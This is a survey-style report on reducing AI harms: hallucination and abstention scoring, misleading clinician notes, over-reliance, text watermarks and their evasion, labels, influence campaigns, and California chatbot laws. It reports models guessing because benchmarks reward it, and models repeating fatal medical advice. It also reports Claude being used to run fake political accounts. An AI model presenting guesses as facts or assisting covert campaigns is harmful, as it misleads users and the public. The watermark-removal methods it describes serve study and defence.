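Search helped a lot on average, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 on law or Opus 4.5 on coding. On research questions, it cut bad references from 28% to 6% of GPT-5.2's claims and from 39% to 7% of Opus 4.5's. The cited source was usually real but still often didn't support the claim (52% for GPT-5.2 and 30% for Opus 4.5). Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being unable to open PDFs of research papers from a link. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 cited more papers, which probably explains some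 of the gap between them.

These figures count true statements with the wrong citation as errors, so they are not the share of statements that were false. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. The questions were meant to be hard. By comparison, GPT-5 with search gets about 95% right on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

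Commercial legal tools search a curated database of law. In a study published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database, although some vendors had advertised such tools as avoiding hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that didn't support it. This is a good definition because either error can mislead a lawyer. The tools date from 2024, so the rates are out of date.

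In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a test in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The 45% also includes problems such as missing context, so the 20% is closer to what most people would call an error rate.

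One can't rank products by comparing these studies, because they use different questions and definitions, and some report the share of claims that are wrong while others report the share of answers that contain an error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten independent claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

### Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance

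Retrieval can't help if no document has the answer, and then the model should abstain. Whether it does depends on how developers score it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − k × (1 − p)

points from answering. This is above 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, answering pays above 50% confidence, with k = 3 above 75%, and with k = 9 above 90%. With no penalty, k is 0 and even a wild guess is worth making.

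Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025) found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose two models both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains, while the other guesses and gets 5 right. The guessing model has the higher accuracy, 65% to 60%. If each error subtracted a point, it would score 30 and the abstaining model 60. Developers use accuracy scores to choose between versions of a model, which gives an advantage to versions that guess.

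Kalai and colleagues showed the same conflict in four real models. They had each model answer SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, compare its two answers and abstain if the two disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
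| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

This check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's measured accuracy. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and otherwise decline to answer. When they did this, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. Users rarely state a penalty, however, and a model that behaves well under explicit rules may still present guesses as facts without them.

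A developer can use the same points as the reward in fine-tuning, so that the model learns to abstain on the kinds of question it usually gets wrong. This works only if the model has an internal signal of how likely it is to be right. There is evidence that larger models do, at least for multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The developer also has to choose k based on how much harm a wrong answer could do. For example, inventing a lift's weight limit could kill someone, so it calls for a higher k than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If k is too high, though, the model will refuse too often.

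Models have become much better at recalling facts. In November 2025, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a recall test that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. The best models at the time scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on the current, harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The same test shows that a model's error rate depends heavily on how error is defined. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get right. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of questions right, so its net score of 67 means that it gets about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, or 12 of the 21 questions in every 100 that it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of only 8%, presumably because it declines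 most questions. A model that never answered would have a rate of 0%. If each wrong answer subtracted 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's net score would drop from 67 to about 43, so the best choice of model might depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Reasoning, decoding and fine-tuning

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, surveyed the measures against hallucination and sorted them into better prompts, retrieval, reasoning, and changes to a model's training or design. They concluded that no single approach eliminates hallucination and that the most promising systems combine prompting or reasoning with retrieval and further training. Their conclusion does not include a figure for how much each part contributes.

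In *HalluHard*, reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's error rate on legal questions without search, but not steadily. The rate was 46% with reasoning off, 29% with a little reasoning, 34% at the medium setting and 26% at the highest. More reasoning made almost no difference to Opus 4.5. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more claims, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

Some methods change decoding, the choice of each next word, to favour factual text. Alansari and Luqman describe an earlier survey that treats decoding as a separate category. The simplest adjustment is to make the choice of words less random, but this seems to achieve little, as Fan and colleagues found that error rates hardly changed with the randomness setting.

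Fine-tuning can reduce factual errors or increase them. Training on human ratings has made models repeat fewer common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on new facts first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it. Fan and colleagues cite a warning from other research that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. A developer who teaches a model new facts therefore needs to check afterwards whether it still declines questions it can't answer.

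### When the text in the prompt is wrong

Retrieval relies on the text in the prompt being better than the model's memory. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested what happens when that text is worse. They turned 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into patient descriptions and added a doctor's notes. In the misleading version, the notes left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps that an inexperienced doctor might plausibly take. Clinicians rated how much harm each step could do, and 246 were potentially harmful. In the standing instructions, the researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

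The team then tested three prompting measures on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash: telling the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician, adding a sentence before the notes in which the doctor admitted to being unsure, and doing both. Each model completed 1,220 simulations for each measure and type of notes, 20 per case.

Without these measures, the misleading notes made GPT-5 less likely to include the correct diagnosis in its list (65.1% of simulations, compared with 75.5% without any notes). The other two models lost about three percentage points. The measures recovered most or all of the loss and did not reduce the benefit of good notes. The results for harmful steps, averaged over the three models, were less even:

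| Potential harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs, before and after | Repeated in more than half of the runs, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 53.1% → 20.7% | 23.2% → 2.8% |
| Moderate | 53.5% → 19.0% | 24.2% → 1.2% |
| Severe | 31.1% → 23.5% | 7.7% → 0.5% |
| Death | 29.6% → 23.5% | 3.7% → 2.9% |

The prompts worked best against the less dangerous advice. Almost a quarter of the potentially fatal steps still turned up at least once in 20 runs, and a doctor who asks only once might get one of those answers. The measures helped least with GPT-5. The published percentages imply that there were only 27 potentially fatal steps. GPT-5 repeated 11 of them before the measures and 10 to 14 afterwards, depending on the measure. These numbers are too small to show whether the prompts made any difference to GPT-5's most dangerous advice.

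Running the model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs did better, cutting the share of potentially fatal steps that remained from 32.1% to 5.3% across all 21 model configurations in the study. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps, and a hospital would have to pay for 20 answers to get one.

Making a model harder to persuade can also make it reject valid corrections, so it isn't a solution either. With the most reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a plausible wrong argument 94% of the time, up from 54% without reasoning. But when its first diagnosis was wrong and a doctor argued for the right one, it switched only 26% of the time, down from 86% without reasoning.

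### Whether fewer errors lead to better decisions

Lopez and colleagues did not measure what doctors did with the advice, and the medical experiment by Bean and colleagues showed that people can do badly with a model that does well alone. The important measure is how many errors users miss. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and its users notice half of the errors, 10% of its answers mislead them. A better model that is wrong only 10% of the time misleads its users just as often if they have stopped checking.

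People tend to trust search tools based on language models too much. In experiments published in 2025, Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people research a purchase with either an ordinary search engine or one based on a language model. Those using the language model were faster, and about as accurate when its information was right, but they relied on it too heavily when it was wrong. A second experiment used colour to highlight information that might be incorrect, and users then spotted substantially more of the errors and made better decisions.

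The way an AI system words its uncertainty also affects how much people rely on its answers. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from an AI system. When the system's answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

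Citations can help even though many are faulty. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

General warnings look less useful. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic puzzles and estimation tasks, and tested measures such as a standing disclaimer and highlighting uncertain text. The measures reduced over-reliance, but people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

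Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right and people follow 90% of all answers, right or wrong. A disclaimer that lowers this to 80% for right and wrong answers alike stops them from following one wrong answer and nine right ones. The disclaimer at the bottom of a chatbot's window is of this kind because it is the same for every answer. To do more good than harm, a warning has to appear mainly on doubtful answers, which requires the product to have a reliable estimate of its own confidence. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested were all overconfident, so a warning based on their confidence would have been missing from many of the answers that needed it.

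## Marking machine-written text and disrupting influence campaigns

Sources and well-placed warnings help people who want accurate answers from a language model, but they do little against someone who uses a model to mislead others. An influence campaign is a covert or deceptive attempt to change what a group of people believes. Researchers and social media platforms had documented hundreds of such campaigns before language models could write convincingly, so measures aimed at the models can deal with only part of the problem.

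### Four places to stop a campaign

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) draws on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. It describes how an influence campaign could use a language model, from building the model to changing someone's beliefs. Such a campaign needs four things, and defenders can try to take away any of them.

| What the campaign needs | Example of a measure | Main limitation |
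| --- | --- | --- |
| A model that writes convincing text | Make the model's output detectable | Developers would have to coordinate |
| Access to the model | Restrict who may use it and for what | Models already released stay available |
| Accounts and websites to spread the text | Platforms and AI companies jointly identify it | Some platforms won't take part |
| People who believe it | Teach media literacy | People may also lose trust in legitimate content |

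Goldstein and colleagues judged each measure by four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can build it. Social feasibility is whether companies and governments have the incentives and legal powers to carry it out, preferably without needing everyone else to agree. Downside risk covers side effects such as censorship, and impact is how far the measure would reduce the threat. The criteria often conflict. Removing all machine-written text from the internet would have an enormous impact, but nobody can do it. Warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less.

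They called the exercise inherently speculative, but several of their judgements have held up. They expected language models to let propagandists publish more. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues found that this had happened at DCWeekly, a propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site adopted AI tools, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and the articles remained about as persuasive as before.

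Goldstein and colleagues also thought that machine-written propaganda could be persuasive, and in 2024 Goldstein and another team tested this on 8,221 Americans. About 24% of those who had read no article agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47% of those who had read real propaganda articles and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's versions.

They were less sure about making output detectable, and they expected propagandists to switch to models without a mark. In 2023 it was an open question whether developers could make output detectable at all. Developers have since shown that they can for long passages of ordinary prose.

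### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In the version John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the model uses a secret key and the preceding text to select a set of favoured words, then slightly raises their probability before choosing the next word. The set changes at every step, so a reader sees nothing unusual.

A detector that has the key can repeat the division for each word in a passage and count the favoured ones. Let T be the number of words, G the number of favoured words and γ the share of the vocabulary that the rule favours. Unmarked text should contain about γT favoured words. The detector calculates

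z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations. Suppose a passage has 200 words, 130 of them favoured, and the rule favours half of the vocabulary. Unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 7. The score is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Roughly one unmarked passage in 90,000 would score that high by chance.

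The mark is much easier to detect in longer texts. If 65% of the words are favoured, as in this example, z equals 0.3 × √T. A social media post of 40 words then scores only 1.9, and about 1 unmarked post in 35 would score that high by chance. Twenty such posts from one account, scored together, reach 8.5. Goldstein and colleagues guessed in 2023 that nobody would be able to trace a single post to a model, but that tracing a large body of text might be possible. These figures are consistent with their guess, provided that the account used the same marked model throughout.

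The most widely used watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, changes how the model draws each word from its probabilities without changing the probabilities themselves. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each. In the simplest case, the software draws two candidates and uses the key to choose between them if they differ. If the key ranks "overcast" higher here, the software picks it whenever at least one of the two draws produces it, which happens 75% of the time. At another point in the text the key may rank "grey" higher, so on average neither word becomes more common. The real system runs a tournament with several rounds of these comparisons.

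The same example shows why a watermark is faint in factual text. If one word has a probability of 99%, the two draws differ only about 2% of the time, so the key rarely affects which word is chosen.

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google's live test of about 20 million responses found no statistically significant drop in users' feedback. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran this test itself and published only aggregate results. The test also used a setting designed so that the watermark does not change the quality of any single response. It therefore shows that the method works in a product with very many users, but adds little to the mathematical argument that the watermark preserves quality.

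Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 with a version of the same method, and some users objected that it would damage Claude's writing and especially its code. Nobody outside the company can compare Claude with and without the watermark, so Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On 500 prose prompts, the watermark changed the text no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers. On 364 programming problems, it made no measurable difference to one model and lowered the other's share of correct programs from 63.8% to 60.7%.

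### Short, edited and unmarked text

Nemecek and colleagues then tested whether a detector could find the watermark. They set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The last two rows of the table give the chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one, which would be 50% if the detector scored texts at random.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked prose detected, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
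| Marked prose detected, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Marked prose scores higher, full length | 78% | 82% |
| Marked code scores higher, full length | 55% | 57% |

The detector missed more than 40% of marked passages even when they were 400 tokens long, which is several paragraphs. For code, it was barely better than guessing. More than a quarter of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so few choices about what to write. The experiment used a simple detector and SynthID-Text's default setting, so a company with a better detector or a stronger watermark might get better results. Neither Google nor Anthropic has published how its detector is calibrated.

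Even light editing weakens the signal considerably. In SynthID-Text, the key's effect on word choice generally depends on the previous four tokens, so changing one token also spoils the evidence from the next four. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, only about 59% of the evidence survives (0.9⁵). A passage that scored 4.2 would then score about 2.5. Paraphrasing the text with another model can remove most of the signal, and translating it with another tool removes the watermark altogether. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge watermarks, which would let a propagandist make a genuine document look machine-written.

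Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that detecting the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. If a refugee writes a statement in Arabic and has Claude translate it, the English version carries the watermark even though all the ideas are the refugee's. Light proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a detectable signal.

Some people also fear that a watermark could identify them. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing about the user. That is true of the published method, but a company could give each customer a different key and find the source of a text by checking which key matches. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test can rule this out, so they call for independent audits of the keys.

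Each company's detector also recognises only that company's watermark. There is no shared detector, so a platform checking a suspicious post would have to ask Google, Anthropic and every other company in turn. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that the company's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. It also warns that some older Claude models may not mark their text reliably if a programmer changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words.

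The largest gap in watermarking is text from models that don't add a mark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the step that chooses each word, so they can leave the watermark out. Goldstein and colleagues predicted this weakness. A watermark can identify a student or a careless spammer who uses a popular chatbot, but a state agency can easily avoid it.

### Detecting machine-written text without a watermark

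Other detectors look for signs of machine authorship in the text itself, such as phrases that models overuse or unusually predictable wording. They don't need the AI company's cooperation, but early ones performed poorly. In OpenAI's tests in January 2023, its classifier caught 26% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones. The company withdrew it six months later because of its low accuracy.

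False accusations fell mainly on non-native English speakers. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that such speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of machine authorship, and people with smaller vocabularies write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to about 12%, so the writers could have avoided most of the accusations by using ChatGPT.

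Newer commercial detectors do much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three of them and an open-source one on texts of different lengths and kinds. The commercial detectors beat the open-source one, and the best, Pangram, almost never missed machine-written text or flagged human writing by mistake. This contradicts the common belief that such detection can't work. But as with harm detectors, a low average error rate can hide a high rate for one group, so a school should check the rate for students like its own before it punishes anyone.

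Watermark detectors check for a key rather than writing style, so the Stanford result does not apply to them directly. Watermarks could still burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI to correct their writing. In 2024, OpenAI gave this as one reason for not releasing a text watermark it had already built. Nemecek and colleagues also cite tests in 11 languages where watermarks were easier to detect in some than in others.

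### What labels do to readers

Labeling text as machine-written lets readers use the results of detection. A label helps against propaganda only if readers notice it and then find the message less persuasive. Many studies measure how much people trust the text or its author, which is a step between the two.

The clearest experiment on persuasion is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In it, 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in support of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

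Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. An AI had in fact written it, so without the label, most people would have missed this. However, the experiment put the label directly in front of them, so the 94.6% does not measure how many would notice one while scrolling through a feed.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. Compared with no label, it changed the effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it might have removed up to about a sixth of the messages' effect, but probably not more. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they intended to share them. However, the messages moved older participants about 3 points less when the label named an AI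 than when it named a human expert.

Gallegos and colleagues chose four subjects on which few people had strong views, and they suggest that factual arguments may persuade regardless of who makes them. A label might reduce the persuasiveness of an emotional personal story more. The researchers also corrected factual errors in the messages by hand, so the messages persuaded people without false claims. This supports Goldstein and colleagues' doubt that more truthful models would stop propaganda.

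Labels have a clearer effect on trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people were trusted less if they disclosed that they had used AI. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found that labeling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling them false. It also applied to true headlines and to headlines written by people, apparently because readers assumed that AI had done all the work, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025).

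People can lose trust in AI-generated information and still be influenced by it. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* measured both trust and influence in 1,223 people. Warning them in advance about AI as a source lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce a misleading article's influence on their reasoning. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the false claims did reduce the article's influence, and combining the correction with the advance warning eliminated it.

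Other studies have found that labels weaken a message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, cites an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from an AI instead of a human. But people may call an argument weak and still change their minds. Gallegos and colleagues measured the change in people's views, so their result is better evidence about propaganda.

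Labels on AI-generated content can even make false claims more believable. The Debrief reports on an experiment in which 433 people rated social media posts about subjects such as food safety and heart disease. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible, but it often made false ones seem more credible. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes labels that reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures but made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with ordinary photographs, apparently because they took the missing label as a sign that the post was true. Labelling only some machine-made content may therefore make the rest more convincing.

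Labels that warn of possible harm may work better than labels that only say AI was used. *Unspectacular Feed* cites research in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but harm warnings were better at discouraging sharing. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to like or share the posts. However, someone must establish that a post is misleading before adding a harm warning, which is slower and more contentious than detecting a watermark.

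### Labelling laws and how platforms apply them

Both the EU and China now require labels. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Those who publish the content have a separate duty to tell readers when they use deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for its publication. This exemption protects newspapers that use AI for drafts, but a propaganda site with a named editor might also try to claim it. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, such as people who post for fun, are also exempt.

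By the end of July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to meet these duties, according to the European Commission. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that the code combines watermarks with digitally signed metadata, which is attached to a file and records where it came from. Goldstein and colleagues had feared that this much coordination between developers might be impossible. The law has achieved a good deal of it among the best-known companies, but the people behind covert campaigns are not expected to label their own work.

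China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) reports that they require visible labels on specified kinds of AI-generated content and hidden identifiers in the metadata. The rules also require platforms to check for such content, and they forbid maliciously removing or hiding the labels. They therefore cover more of the route from the model to the reader than the EU's AI Act does. The EU regulates platforms mainly through the Digital Services Act, which lists labels among the measures that very large platforms can take but does not strictly require them.

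The most detailed audit so far covers Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts at the end of August 2026, mostly with search terms such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 of them by hand. Searches on these sensitive subjects returned 43 deepfakes, of which the platforms had labelled 14 (33%). Because there were so few cases, the true share labelled could be from about 20% to 47%. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

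The researchers also uploaded content from ten popular AI tools with the standard signs of its origin intact. These uploads should have been easy to label, but the platforms labelled only 61% of them and often stripped out the hidden signals afterwards. Users may also miss the labels that platforms do apply, since 40% of AI labels on Instagram appeared only in the post's description.

The results are still better than those of earlier audits. In June 2025 the non-profit AI Forensics found labels on about half of AI-generated posts on TikTok and fewer than a quarter of those on Instagram. The audits chose posts differently, so the comparison is rough. Rijsbosch and colleagues also stress that they did not assess whether the platforms broke the law.

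They examined only images and video, and text is harder to label. When someone copies a paragraph into a post, the file's metadata isn't copied with it, so the platform can rely only on the watermark. Many posts are too short for a watermark to be detected.

### Banning the accounts behind campaigns

AI companies can also act at the second stage by banning users who run campaigns. They don't need a watermark for this, because they can see what people ask their models to write. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, over the previous three months. By October 2025 it had reported on more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some run by scammers and hackers.

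OpenAI rated the first five campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6 for how far they had spread beyond their original audience, and none scored above 2. In April 2025, Anthropic described a more elaborate case in which a commercial operator had used Claude to run about 100 fake political accounts. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each account should like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

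These reports are useful evidence of how propagandists use language models and suggest that most of the campaigns the companies found had little reach, but they don't show that the bans reduced that reach. OpenAI's ratings describe how far a campaign had spread by the time the company wrote about it, so a campaign that was failing anyway would also get a low rating. The companies can report only the campaigns they have detected, and the most skilful ones may be missing.

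Displacement is a serious concern because a banned group can open new accounts or change models. OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian campaign called Stop News in 2024 and found the same campaign using ChatGPT again in 2025. CopyCop, the Russian network that DCWeekly belonged to, relied on OpenAI's models at first. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that the network had switched to its own altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 and was setting up hundreds of new websites. Its operators may have wanted to avoid bans, or may have found Llama cheaper or less restrictive. Either way, an AI company could no longer stop them by closing an account.

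These cases make displacement plausible but do not show how common it is. To measure it, an AI company would have to tell platforms which campaigns it had banned and when. The platforms could then count the campaigns' posts and readers before and after each ban, and compare the counts with those for similar campaigns that kept their access.

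## Laws, company commitments and limits on access

AI companies voluntarily banned the accounts behind these influence campaigns and decided what to publish about the results. A government can require such bans and reports. But a law reduces harm only if companies or users change their behaviour, and the change needed depends on the kind of rule.

### What each kind of rule has to change

| Kind of rule | Example | What has to happen before anyone is safer |
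| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty on a product | A chatbot must refer suicidal users to a crisis line | The company builds a referral that appears at the right moment, and the user contacts the line |
| Liability | Injured users can sue | The company expects to lose money and changes the product |
| Disclosure | A chatbot must state that it is not human | The user notices and relies on it less |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious failures to an authority | Someone finds the cause, and companies with the same fault fix it |
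| Outside testing | An independent auditor examines the product | The company changes or withdraws a product that does badly |
| Limits on access | Children may not use a product | The children don't get the same thing elsewhere |

Suppose 80% of companies comply with a rule to display a warning, and the warning changes what 5% of their users do. If all the companies have the same number of users, the rule changes what 4% of users do. Full compliance would raise this to 5%, while a warning that worked on twice as many people would raise it to 8%. Compliance is much easier to check than the warning's effect, because a regulator can look at a company's screens but not at its users' decisions.

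### California's first companion chatbot law

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used a companion chatbot. It also cites a study in which 3% of young adults who used one said it had temporarily halted their suicidal thoughts. Rules that drive people away from these products could therefore do some harm as well as good.

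The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, a definition that probably includes some general-purpose assistants. It exempts customer-service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

The company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. If the company knows that a user is under 18, it has three further duties:

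- tell the user that the chatbot is an AI
- remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human
- take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

These extra duties depend on the company knowing the user's age, so a company that never asks has fewer of them. The break reminder also applies only to continuing conversations, so a teenager who chats for 40 minutes ten times a day may never see one.

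SB 243 relies on private lawsuits and makes no agency responsible for checking compliance. Someone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees and damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that it is unclear how effective a company's safeguards must be to satisfy the law. A company whose protocol misses many users in danger could still argue that it has complied.

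From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The office will publish the data. The referral counts will be hard to interpret, because an increase could mean that a chatbot has more users, that its users are in greater distress, or that the company has made its detector more sensitive. The reports need not include the number of users, the number of false alarms or how many people contacted the crisis service. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Assembly analysis, required companies to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law requires neither.

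In a 2026 commentary, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius argued that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may be ineffective or even harmful. According to the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they warn that a reminder can distress someone who gets comfort from a chatbot and is already sad that it isn't a person. In extreme cases, they think, it could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They based this argument on earlier research and did not test the reminders that California requires. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

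No published study seems to have tested whether SB 243 reduced harm to users, and even testing whether it changed the chatbots' responses would have been difficult. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found no earlier reproducible method for comparing the safety of companion products under identical conditions. Without comparable measurements from 2025, nobody can tell how much the products changed when the law took effect.

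### Adam's Law

California has already replaced part of SB 243 with SB 1119, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The new law is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must now either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, so a company can no longer avoid these duties by not asking users their age.

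The law's full text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, is far more specific than SB 243. From 1 July 2027, a companion chatbot open to children must by default:

- stop a single session after one hour
- stop all chatting after two hours a day
- send no push notifications
- not carry memories of earlier conversations into new ones, with some exceptions from the age of 16.

Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of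 serious harm.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's three duties towards known minors, but most of the duties replacing them start six months later. Neither law requires the three-hour reminder in the first half of 2027. The general duty to have a suicide protocol continues during that period.

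Adam's Law should produce better evidence than SB 243. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and independent auditors must describe how the company tested whether its safeguards work. But the first audits aren't due until January 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That exemption probably covers most companies that sell only companion chatbots. The full audit reports will be confidential, though companies must publish summaries.

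### Age checks and parental controls

All these protections depend on identifying children. For apps, Adam's Law uses an age signal from the phone or computer. Whoever sets up the device enters the user's age, and the operating system passes the age bracket to the app. This can work well when a parent sets up the device for a child, but a child using a phone that a parent set up for themselves will look like an adult. When someone uses a chatbot through a web browser, there may be no signal, and the company must make its own reasonable determination of the user's age. Under draft rules that Eichen and Leong describe, it could estimate age from a face or check an identity document, but it could not rely on the age the user gives.

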